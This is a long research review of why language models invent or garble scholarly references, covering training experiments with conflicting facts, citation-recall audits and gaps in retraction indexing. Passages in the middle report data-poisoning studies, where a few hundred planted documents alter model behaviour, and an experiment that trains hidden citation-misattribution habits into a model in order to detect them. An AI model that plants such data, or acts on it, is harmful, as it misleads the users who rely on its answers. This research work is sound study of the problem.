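Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training GPT-2-style models of many sizes from scratch on invented biographies. When training repeated each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about two bits per parameter (one bit answers one yes-or-no question). With 100 repetitions, they stored about one. A biography holds roughly 48 bits, so at 100 repetitions a model with 100 million parameters could store about two million biographies.

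Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the biographies until they made up only an eighth of the text. The rest was filler about people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. At 100 repetitions, the models stored up to 20 times less about the people in the original biographies, which would cut two million to about 100,000. More repetition helped, but even at 1,000 repetitions the models stored 1.3 times less than they had at 100 without the filler.

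The filler did harm because each piece was new and unpredictable, not because it contradicted anything. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced it with text that endlessly repeated the same 1,000 people, the harm disappeared. By this measure, a page number that appears once in the training text is filler whether it is right or wrong, so correcting it would free no space in the model. The experiment supports Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that models invent references because they have limited room to store real ones.

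Allen-Zhu and Li undid most of the damage by putting the same special symbol at the start of every useful biography, without giving the model any hint of what it meant. At 100 repetitions, the drop in how much the models stored shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. At 300 repetitions, the models stored as much as they had at 100 without filler. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the symbol to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, but their result doesn't establish whether such a label helps as much in ordinary pretraining text. The symbol also marked only which text was worth storing. It couldn't help the models choose between two versions of a fact, because their text had only one version of each.

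### Two versions of one fact

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made true and false versions compete. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once with an error. Krestnikov then measured

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the probabilities that it gives to the $k$ errors that could have occurred in that problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its text would score 50%.

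Comparing the correct answer with one error at a time can overstate a model's preference for it. If a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, each gets a small part of the probability, so the correct answer beats any one of them even in a model that doesn't prefer it to all of them combined. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on such one-to-one comparisons, and the current version withdraws three of the original claims. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer wins the one-to-one comparison 87% of the time, but its share of the probability is only 59% when all the errors are counted.

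That 59% is for errors chosen at random. Smaller models trained on the same text showed no preference for the correct solution, and models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, scored 55% to 57%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed close to 50% at every size from 86 million parameters up, with one exception, for a rule that corrupted only part of each solution. The models preferred the more common rule even when it was false, giving the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

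The small advantage of correct solutions over random errors probably doesn't carry over to references. Correct solutions follow rules that the model can learn from other problems, but no other reference makes 1143 a more likely first page than 1413 for the barley article, so the model can rely on little besides frequency. Random errors still split their probability. If ten authors each misprint the page differently, no single misprint is nearly as likely as the correct number, and a chatbot that always picks the most likely answer will get it right. Krestnikov saw this effect too. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors solved 53% of test problems, while those trained with the consistent rule solved 36%.

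In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside a model that has learned two conflicting versions of a fact. They continued the pretraining of four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had a second biography that named a different university or employer. A companion set of models was trained on only one biography of each person.

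A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and the team read off the provisional answer at each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both models' predictions grew steadily more certain until layer 40. After that, the clean model put almost all its probability on one answer, while the other spread its probability over competing answers. The other three pairs showed the same pattern. The second version was apparently stored alongside the first instead of replacing it.

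This complicates one of the tests for where a false reference comes from. A wrong year that changes from one attempt to the next looks like a guess, but a model that has learned both 2016 and 2019 would also change its answer. Asking the question dozens of times helps to tell these cases apart, because the model that learned two years should keep returning to them, whereas guesses should scatter over many.

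### Whether models learn which sources to believe

A text's style can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on texts about 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, each written in a different style, with five texts per set. The team then checked which set the model gave the higher probability. The model favored newspaper style over novel style in 64% of cases, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50%). These clues would rarely help a model choose the correct version of a reference, because the right page number and the wrong one both appear in scholarly papers.

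Source names could help more. Li and colleagues began some biographies with the name of an invented newspaper. For some of the invented people, they added texts that agreed with one group of newspapers more often than with the other. For the remaining people, who had only two conflicting biographies, the model favoured the group that had usually matched the majority. It favoured neither group when the extra texts supported both equally. When the newspaper's name came at the end of a biography instead of the beginning, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups.

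Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) isolated this kind of learning in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by meaningless strings. Separate definitions stated which string stood for whom, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also meaningless strings. Definitions with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, while those with the second never did.

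In the second stage, the model read definitions of new strings, each again marked with one of the two tags, but no questions. When the team asked about these strings, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage favoured either tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The effect was weak in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a toy task. It remains unexplained why, when asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one.

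In both experiments, a "reliable" source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. For bibliographic data, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. Indexes copy Crossref's mistakes, so Crossref would look reliable even where it is wrong. In the literature that Greenberg traced, the six papers with contrary evidence would look unreliable because hundreds of others disagree with them.

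A model may adopt a source's claims even if it recognises the source as doubtful. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model rated many training documents as very likely machine-written but still adopted their claims when trained on them.

### How much false text it takes

The best-known measurement of how the amount of false training text affects a model comes from medicine. Alber and colleagues added false medical statements to a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their *Nature Medicine* article. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false statements made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

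A developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have noticed nothing, and would probably miss bibliographic errors too, since tests of general language ability don't cover details such as an article's first page number.

One part in 100,000 can also be a lot of text. The largest OLMo model was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, so that fraction would be 46 million tokens, enough for about a million references. The number of copies may also predict the effect better than the fraction, which Tay based his doubts on. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 harmful documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

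These results don't transfer directly, because the harmful documents all taught the same behaviour. A wrong year for the barley article does nothing to reinforce a wrong volume for an article on wheat. Researchers who want a model to hold one particular false fact use far more text than any misprint has. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a 2026 paper, used 10,000 documents for this, whereas the commonest misprint of the Kosterlitz and Thouless article has 78 copies. (10,000 is what the researchers chose, and fewer might have been enough.)

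Models also learn poorly from copied references. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), an earlier experiment on invented biographies raised recall from 9.7% to 96.6% by describing each person in several wordings. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on one repeated sentence were much worse at answering new questions about the fact than models trained on varied examples. A reference changes a little between citation styles but keeps the same parts in nearly the same order. A model may therefore read an incorrect reference 78 times and still not repeat it when answering a question.

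### From invented people to papers

Invented biographies are in one respect a good model of ghost references, because the people in them don't exist and models still learned about them. Training doesn't check a record against the world, so a model should learn "Education Governance and Datafication" as easily as a real paper with the same number of mentions in similar wording. With only 43 citations, though, the title shouldn't be very easy to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much at 100 repetitions as at 1,000, even though their biographies varied in wording.

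Errors that nobody copies should have almost no effect on what a model says about a paper. Where the correct details appear several times, they outnumber the error, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* describes an experiment in which a model learned a little from each encounter with a fact and then lost part of it. Such errors are also too rare to crowd out other facts, since that took filler making up seven-eighths of the text. The exception is an obscure paper whose only mention is wrong, but a model would probably not remember a correct mention either.

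Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying. Most records in the English version of CNKI list only the first author of a Chinese paper, which is much closer to Krestnikov's consistent false rule than to a random misprint. If most English text about these papers has the same fault, his results give no reason to expect a model to filter it out. The model might even learn the pattern and name a single author for Chinese papers it has never read about.

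Judging by these experiments, the most worrying miscitations are those that a whole field repeats, such as the claim about β amyloid. They appear in hundreds of papers, in varied wording and a formal style, and they agree with the majority. Each of these features made models learn a claim better in at least one experiment.

### An experiment on false records

All of this is inferred from training experiments that used text about people, arithmetic and medicine. No one appears to have published an experiment in which they trained a model on deliberately corrupted bibliographic records and measured what it then said about the papers.

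Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, come closest to testing the effect of wrong bibliographic records. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 200 examples that name the wrong author for a work, and did the same with a variant that others had already trained to make up citations. They wanted to detect hidden habits by adjusting only part of a model and seeing how quickly it learns a related habit, and the method distinguished the variant from the original. But this training teaches a model to misattribute works in general, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model repeats a particular wrong record.

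Other researchers have tested reference-checking programs on references with deliberate errors. *CiteCheck* (2026) altered 626 of 982 citations. *CiteAudit* (2026) made 2,500 false references, 1,000 with a wrong title, 1,000 with wrong authors and 500 with an error in another field. Its methods for making errors could be reused to prepare training text.

A decisive experiment would pretrain a model on ordinary text mixed with references to invented papers, which the model can't know from anywhere else. Researchers would assign each paper at random to one of five groups:

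| Group | 50 references to each paper | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | All correct | Mistakes that occur without any false text |
| Scattered errors | 40 correct, 10 with different wrong page numbers | Whether errors that disagree cancel out |
| Copied error | 40 correct, 10 with the same wrong page number | Whether the wrong number appears in about 20% of answers |
| Regular error | All list only the first author | Whether the model extends the pattern to other papers |
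| Ghost | All alike, but the text never includes the article itself | Whether the model asserts that the paper exists |

For the other four groups, the training text would also include the article. With 1,000 papers in each group, researchers could measure a 20% error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. They should repeat the design with 10 and 500 references per paper, in the same proportions, to test how the number of copies affects the results. In total, the experiments would use 15,000 papers and 2.8 million references. At 50 tokens each, the references would total 140 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 260 billion on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model.

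A second model would train on the same text with every error corrected and the ghosts removed. Training on thousands of wrong references might also lead a model to produce more false details about papers whose records were correct, and only comparing the two models on those papers would show that.

The researchers would ask both models about the papers many times, in several wordings and without retrieval. They would sort the answers into correct ones, planted errors, new errors and "I don't know". They would run this test before and after the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, since tuning changes how readily a model guesses. The effect of the false records would be the first model's rate of mistakes minus the second's.

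To apply the result to real chatbots, researchers would also need to know how often each mixture of right and wrong references occurs in real training text. Anyone can count this for the OLMo models, because their training text is open to search. If a wrong page number has to appear more often than the right one before a model repeats it, counting the papers for which this happens would put an upper limit on how many of OLMo's false page numbers come from copied errors.

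## Tests of what models recall about papers

Outsiders can't change the text that a company like OpenAI trains its chatbots on, but anyone can ask a chatbot for references and check them. In the usual test, researchers turn off search so the model must rely on its training. They ask for papers on a topic, or for the reference missing from a passage. Then they look up each title in one or more indexes and compare the authors, year, journal and page numbers with the record.

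These tests use the index as the answer key, so a model that repeats an error in the index is marked correct. For example, if OpenAlex and the model both date the barley article 2016, the year counts as correct. Google Scholar also has an entry for the ghost reference "Education Governance and Datafication", so a checker who searches for that title could take it for a real paper. The tests are therefore much better at measuring how often models make up details than how often they repeat other people's errors. They also can't detect a missing retraction flag, because an accurate reference to a retracted paper passes every check.

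### Citation counts and recall

In the test mentioned earlier, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then searched Google Scholar for the titles. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely right, 68 matched a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched no paper.

Niimi expected the model to do better on papers that its training text mentions more often. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so Niimi used citation counts as a substitute. Sentence-BERT scored how close each reference was in meaning to the real paper's details. For 81 references to existing papers, the score rose with the logarithm of the number of citations $c$:

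$$\text{score} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \ln c$$

The correlation was 0.75, and each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to the score.

Niimi also concludes that the model recalls papers almost word for word above about 1,000 citations, but the data show only that perfect recall becomes possible at roughly that point, where it is still far from assured. The threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper that the model reproduced almost perfectly, which had 1,248 citations. The model made mistakes about papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. At 1,000 citations the formula gives a score of only 0.74, and one reference with made-up co-authors, journal, volume and pages scored 0.80.

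In a second comparison, references above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25 points out of 2 for accuracy, and those below it averaged 0.73. Most of that gap may come from the 17 invented references, which presumably all went into the lower group because invented papers have no citations. Without them, that group would average about 1.09.

In a follow-up, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) checked seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors became more accurate as citations rose, starting at fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when the topic was popular rather than recalling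 it. The prompt is a simpler possible explanation, because it specified "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. In all four faulty references that Niimi prints as typical errors, the wrong year is 2023.

Citation counts could also reflect things other than repetition. Famous papers are more often free to read, so the training text is more likely to include their full text. Blog posts and lecture notes also describe them in many different wordings, and varied wording helped models learn in the experiments on invented biographies. Famous papers often have authors who are well known for other work, too. The counts also date from October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's training text ends, so they overstate how often that text mentions papers that became popular late.

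Famous papers also tend to have better index records. A model would do worse on obscure papers whether it copied its mistakes from indexes or had too little to learn from, so the correlation can't separate the two causes. Researchers could come closer to separating them with OLMo, by counting the right and wrong versions of each reference in its training text.

### Requests that produce false details

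Some false details come from neither bad records nor missing knowledge. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Each model did this once with reasoning (working through the request before answering) and once with little or none, which gave 1,000 references in total. The request was deliberately hard to satisfy, because much of the best-known work in these areas appeared at conferences, not in journals. The prompt also required the model to fill in every field of each reference.

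Without reasoning, about 75% of GPT-5.2's references and 66% of Gemini's were to conference papers or preprints, despite the restriction to journal articles. Reasoning cut these shares to 13% and 26%, but partly because the models falsely presented more conference papers and preprints as journal articles. The share of references with this error rose from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini. One reference listed a well-known NeurIPS conference paper as an article in a journal of the engineering society IEEE, with a volume and page numbers. Reasoning also doubled the number of papers Gemini invented, from 15 to 30 out of 250 references. For GPT-5.2 the number rose from 20 to 27, which could be chance.

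A model can put the wrong journal in such a reference without having seen that error in any source. The models had probably learned the real venues of the conference papers, since they usually gave them when they didn't reason about the restriction. Niimi didn't repeat the analysis of citation counts for these models, so the correlation of 0.75 is still based only on GPT-4.1.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026) saw a similar effect in longer texts. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, they had four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3, write 36 academic-style documents and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. When the prompt made no such demands, the systems more often made unsupported claims. Nine documents per system on average is too few to show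 how large the effect is, but the result agrees with Niimi's and with the argument that a model penalised for leaving a gap will fill it.

### Why the rates differ so much

Larger audits report that models invent anywhere from a tenth to nearly all of the references they give. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers prompted the models and what they counted.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same prompts on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. Software compared the 69,557 references they produced with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and counted any score below 80 as a hallucination. By this rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude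 Haiku 4.5.

The software scores titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both. The nonexistent rye title and the barley article's title share seven of their nine different words, which gives 47 points. A reference with the rye title, Oppdal and Feld's names and the right year would score 87 and count as real. A correct reference that shortened the barley title to "Salt Tolerance in Coastal Barley" would score 77.5 and count as hallucinated.

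When Naser lowered the pass mark to 65, the range fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%. This range is probably closer to the true rate of ghost references. A model with web search checked 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 to be real papers. Many of the references that the stricter rule rejects are therefore real papers with wrong details.

The totals have a second problem. The rate was 74% for requests for recent papers and 55% for requests for foundational ones, but only 42% for all references together. The total must therefore include easier requests, probably the prompts that supplied a list of papers and asked the model to choose five. If so, the totals understate how often the models invent references from memory. Naser also reports that no model cited anything when the prompt didn't ask for references, and concludes that asking for them causes hallucination.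 But that prompt told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more models than the other studies here and were more careful about what counts as a match. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, they removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it. They called a reference fabricated if its title was in none of four indexes, and they reviewed possible matches by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21% of its references. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4%.

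| Test | Request | Counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niimi, GPT-4.1 | Five recent papers on a topic | No such paper in Google Scholar | 17% |
| Niimi, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | Ten famous journal articles on a topic | No such paper in Google Scholar | 6% to 12% |
| Naser, ten models | Papers on a topic, some from a supplied list | Match below 80 points | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Naser, same references | As above | Match below 65 points | 9.3% to 23.8% |
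| Topaz and colleagues, 26 models | The reference missing from a passage | Title in none of four indexes | 10.2% to 98.4% |

Asking for famous papers lets a model choose the ones it recalls best, but a passage about one narrow finding does not. In Naser's audit, the real papers that models cited had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Between 77% and 92% of them were free to read, versus about half of the literature. In 2024, Algaba and colleagues also found a strong bias towards highly cited papers in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

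A model that rarely invents references can still get their details wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (78% and 77% of the time). But Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of those references and Sonnet in only 29%. No model got every field right in more than 55% of its answers.

### Guessing instead of declining

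Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, uses factual questions on many subjects to measure how often models decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, when they lack a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives false answers to about 24 of the other 40.

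The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly, so answering more questions correctly evidently doesn't keep a model from guessing on the rest.

These models are newer than those in the reference tests, which date from May 2026 at the latest, and the questions aren't about papers. But when Topaz and colleagues asked for references, 24 of the 26 models declined less than 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the time. Differences in the accuracy of training text can hardly explain that gap. How developers tune their models probably has more effect on whether a model fills in a missing detail with a false one.

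### Repeating or recombining

Repeated errors should match ones already in print, whereas guesses should recombine parts of real references and vary between attempts.

Topaz and colleagues came closest to testing for known ghost references. In 50 of their 69 passages, they removed a ghost reference that had appeared in print. They gave the models the surrounding text, which is the strongest cue for repeating the reference, just as Snoswell and colleagues used the old articles to elicit "vegetative electron microscopy". The models hardly ever reproduced the printed ghost, with only 0.1% of identifiers matching and an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Topaz and colleagues give no figure for unrelated titles, but titles on the same medical topic share some wording, so 0.34 may be close to chance.

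The result is weaker evidence against repetition than it looks, because a model can't repeat a ghost printed after its training text was collected and is unlikely to learn one that appears only once in that text. Topaz and colleagues report neither the dates of the 50 ghosts nor the number of papers that cite each one. Their result does show that models don't produce the same ghost when given the same passage.

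No one appears to have run the equivalent test for misprints. Researchers could run it on Kosterlitz and Thouless's article, for which 78 of the 196 wrong references have the same misprint. They could ask a model for the reference a few thousand times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and collect the wrong answers. If the model learned its errors from the literature, about 40% of those answers should contain that misprint. If it guesses, and its guesses are spread evenly over about 50 likely misprints, only about 2% should.

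There is much more evidence that models combine details from different papers. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 about a marketing method, it cited a nonexistent paper with the surnames of two real marketing researchers, the opening words of a real title and the name of a real journal. Niimi also found that it merged famous papers. For example, it gave Ian Goodfellow's article on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, a subtitle that belongs in a survey. Some of the references that Topaz and colleagues collected had the exact title of a real paper but the identifier of an unrelated one. One gave a heart study the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

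Invented references also vary more than real ones. When Naser ran each prompt three times, 29% of the titles that a model gave only once matched a real paper, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Titles were also more likely to be real if more than one model gave them. Of the titles that only one of the ten models gave, 16.5% were real, compared with 87% of those from two models and 96% of those from three or more. Most pairs of models, though, had only 15% to 25% of their titles in common.

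The supplied lists may inflate this agreement, since any two models choosing from the same list will name some of the same real papers. Variation in a model's answers isn't perfect evidence of guessing either, because a model that has learned two conflicting versions of a reference will also switch between them. Naser doesn't report how many different wrong versions of a reference each model gave.

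### Whether human errors are too rare to matter

Tay knows of no direct test but considers human errors "far too infrequent to reliably influence generation". Training experiments give reason to doubt this, because the number of copies seemed to matter more than their share of the training text.

The recall tests also support Tay's conclusion, because models make far more mistakes than appear in the records they might have copied, and mistakes of a different kind. OpenAlex and Web of Science disagree on the publication year in 8.1% of articles and on the number of authors in 1.2%, whereas models get authors wrong more often than years. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, Topaz and colleagues found the wrong year in 4% and a wrong list of authors in 48%. Most of the faulty lists began with the right first author and continued with invented co-authors. The comparison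 is rough, since one figure counts authors and the other checks their names, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports the same weakness in computer science, where authors were the least accurate field for every model tested.

Records in the English version of CNKI leave out the co-authors of Chinese papers, so a model that had learned from them would give too few names. A model that instead adds plausible names of people who did not write the paper has probably learned what author lists in the field look like without learning that paper's list. Most papers that mention a study in their text name only its first author, so the training text contains that name many more times than the others.

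Tay's argument is weakest where an error has no competing correct version, as with widely copied ghost references and mistaken claims that a whole field repeats. These tests cover few such cases. They check whether a paper exists and who wrote it, but not what it found.

Researchers could start on the test that Tay proposed with data that Naser has already published. About 13% of the titles that two models gave, and 4% of those that three or more gave, matched no real paper. Some are probably garbled titles of real papers. Any that are ghosts deserve attention, because independent guesses should rarely agree on a whole title. Researchers could search for them in reference lists published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Finding a shared ghost there would be the first good evidence that models learned one from people. As a control, researchers should run the same search for ghosts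 that only one model gave.

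## Retracted papers: what the indexes record and what models say

The recall tests don't measure whether a model knows that a journal has retracted a paper. Other correct metadata, such as an author list, rarely become wrong later, but when a journal retracts a paper, every older copy of its record that lists it as not retracted becomes wrong.

### From the notice to the index

Suppose the *Journal of Shore Agriculture* retracts Oppdal and Feld's barley article in 2022. The journal publishes a retraction notice, a short separate document that names the article and usually gives a reason. The publisher registers the notice with Crossref under its own DOI and enters the article's DOI, the date and the word "retraction" in a field named "update-to". Because the retraction is recorded in the notice's record, an index's software has to follow the link to mark the article as retracted.

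Some publishers never fill in the field for retractions. Staff at Retraction Watch collect retractions from publishers' websites and PubMed and check each one by hand. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023, and since January 2025 it has included the entries in the records that other services download. Each entry gives its source, either the publisher or Retraction Watch, and the same retraction can appear under both.

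In the example record that Crossref printed when it announced this change, the publisher's entry points to the retracted article, but the Retraction Watch entry points to the retraction notice. This may be a mistake in the announcement, since the line also lacks a quotation mark. Software that took such an entry literally would mark the notice as retracted and leave the article unmarked.

A flag can disappear at several points on this route. According to *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a comparison of public retraction data by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, 26% of the retraction entries in Crossref give the notice and the article the same DOI, leaving no separate notice to find or cite. In one record, the publisher entered the type as "retration". A person would notice the retraction because the article's title begins with "RETRACTED", but a program searching for the correctly spelled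 type would miss it. Such invalid entries are rare, at 365 of about 476,000. In *Retracted articles*, a post on the forum for the reference manager Zotero, a user describes an article that the publisher and Crossref both mark as retracted. The user suspects that Zotero shows no warning for such articles because it relies on Retraction Watch alone.

### False and missing marks in OpenAlex

Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, downloaded all 47,720 records that OpenAlex marked as retracted in March 2024. OpenAlex records retraction in a single true-or-false field. Crossref's data distinguished retractions from corrections and expressions of concern (notices that a paper may have problems), but OpenAlex's software set the field to "true" for any kind of update.

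One of the most cited papers that OpenAlex falsely marked as retracted, by Corman and colleagues, described a laboratory test for the virus that causes COVID-19. The journal had made minor corrections to the paper but never retracted it. After Hauschke and Nazarovets reported the fault, OpenAlex corrected about 2,300 records, nearly 5% of those it had marked as retracted. The false marks were in the data OpenAlex supplied between 22 December 2023 and 19 March 2024, including two complete copies of the index. Any search tool built on one of those copies still has the false marks unless its developers have replaced the data.

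A different fault remained in August 2026. Tesseract Academy looked up retraction notices in OpenAlex and found that it marked 94.5% of them as retracted papers. In a second check, using notices identified by the biomedical index Europe PMC, OpenAlex marked 96% as retracted and Crossref under 1%. A search tool that drops everything OpenAlex marks as retracted will therefore drop these notices as well. This does no harm if the tool also drops the article. But if it drops the notice and keeps an unmarked preprint of the barley study, readers won't see the warning.

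Missing marks seem much rarer. Of 20,779 works that Retraction Watch lists as retracted and OpenAlex contains, only 22 had no mark. However, OpenAlex takes its marks from Retraction Watch, so this shows only that OpenAlex copies the list well. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling the list comprehensive. A harder test would be to look up in OpenAlex the 20,458 works that Crossref's data mark as retracted but Retraction Watch doesn't list.

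### How far the indexes agree

*Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) combined the retraction data of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications that at least one source marked as retracted, all four marked only 1,593 (3%).

The 3% exaggerates the disagreement, because an index can't mark a paper it doesn't contain. A better measure is the 21% of publications that one source marked as retracted while another source had them without a mark. Scopus lacked the mark for 32% of the listed publications it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%. Even these rates may be too high, because 59 of the 201 listed publications that the researchers checked by hand were retraction notices, which an index is right to leave unmarked. A later comparison of eleven databases, *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction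 Indexing*, also found low agreement.

Tesseract Academy found that Crossref and Retraction Watch agreed on 72% of the works that either marked as retracted. Crossref now includes entries from Retraction Watch, so some of that agreement may come from a single entry counted twice.

These studies show that a developer's choice of index affects which retracted papers a search tool can recognise. They measure how the lists differ, though, and finding out which list is right requires checking each publisher's website.

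### Citations after the retraction

A language model's training text about a paper is mostly what other people wrote about it, and few of them mention its retraction. About 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to Bakker (2025) in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, a presentation to the US National Academies.

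Citations made before a paper was retracted couldn't have mentioned the retraction. Tesseract Academy collected 176,623 citations to 391 of the most-cited retracted works, and 29% of those with a known date came after the retraction. If 5% of these later citations mention the retraction, then only about 1.5% of all citations do. This estimate is rough because the 29% and 5% figures come from different sets of papers. It is probably too low for Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article linking a vaccine to autism, since many of the 1,171 papers that cited it after its retraction presumably did so to criticise it.

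Citing a paper after its retraction isn't always a mistake. The paper cited most often after its retraction is a trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 and replaced with a corrected analysis. Someone who cites the original may be relying on a finding that the corrected version supports.

If a model learns whichever version of a claim is more common, it will probably learn the retracted one when only one citation in 70 mentions the retraction. News reports add warnings for famous cases, but most retractions get no news coverage.

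### Asking models whether a paper still stands

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, without web access. To give them the best chance of knowing about the retractions, he started with a list of retracted or questionable articles and took those that had received the most attention on social media. He kept the 161 that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. He gave each model an article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said.

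To see how often the models wrongly called an article retracted, he also asked them about 34,070 other articles from eight MDPI journals, once with the full text and once with only the title and abstract.

| Model | Retracted articles recognised (of 161) | False claims of retraction, full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 0 |

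The models failed to recognise 82% to 88% of the retracted articles, and the ones they did recognise were mostly the same. All three models gave the right answer for 14 articles, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, and no model did for 125. The retractions of those 14 probably appeared most often in the training text, though Thelwall didn't count mentions.

Even correct answers usually included wrong details. The models often named the wrong journal and nearly always gave the wrong volume. Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to problems that included data fabrication. According to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned the reliability of the electrical data.

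The prompt may have led the test to understate the models' knowledge of retractions. It instructed them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. It also left out the authors' names and the journal. A news report about a retraction is more likely to name the authors than to repeat the abstract, so a model might have recognised "the barley study by Oppdal and Feld" but not the abstract.

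On the full texts of the other articles, the models made 55 false claims of retraction and gave 48,977 correct answers, a false-claim rate of 0.11%. With the title and abstract alone, they made 28 false claims. The full-text rate excludes almost half of the replies, which gave no answer or did not follow the required format, mostly for unknown reasons. Three articles in this set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and with the full text the models identified the retraction in eight of nine cases.

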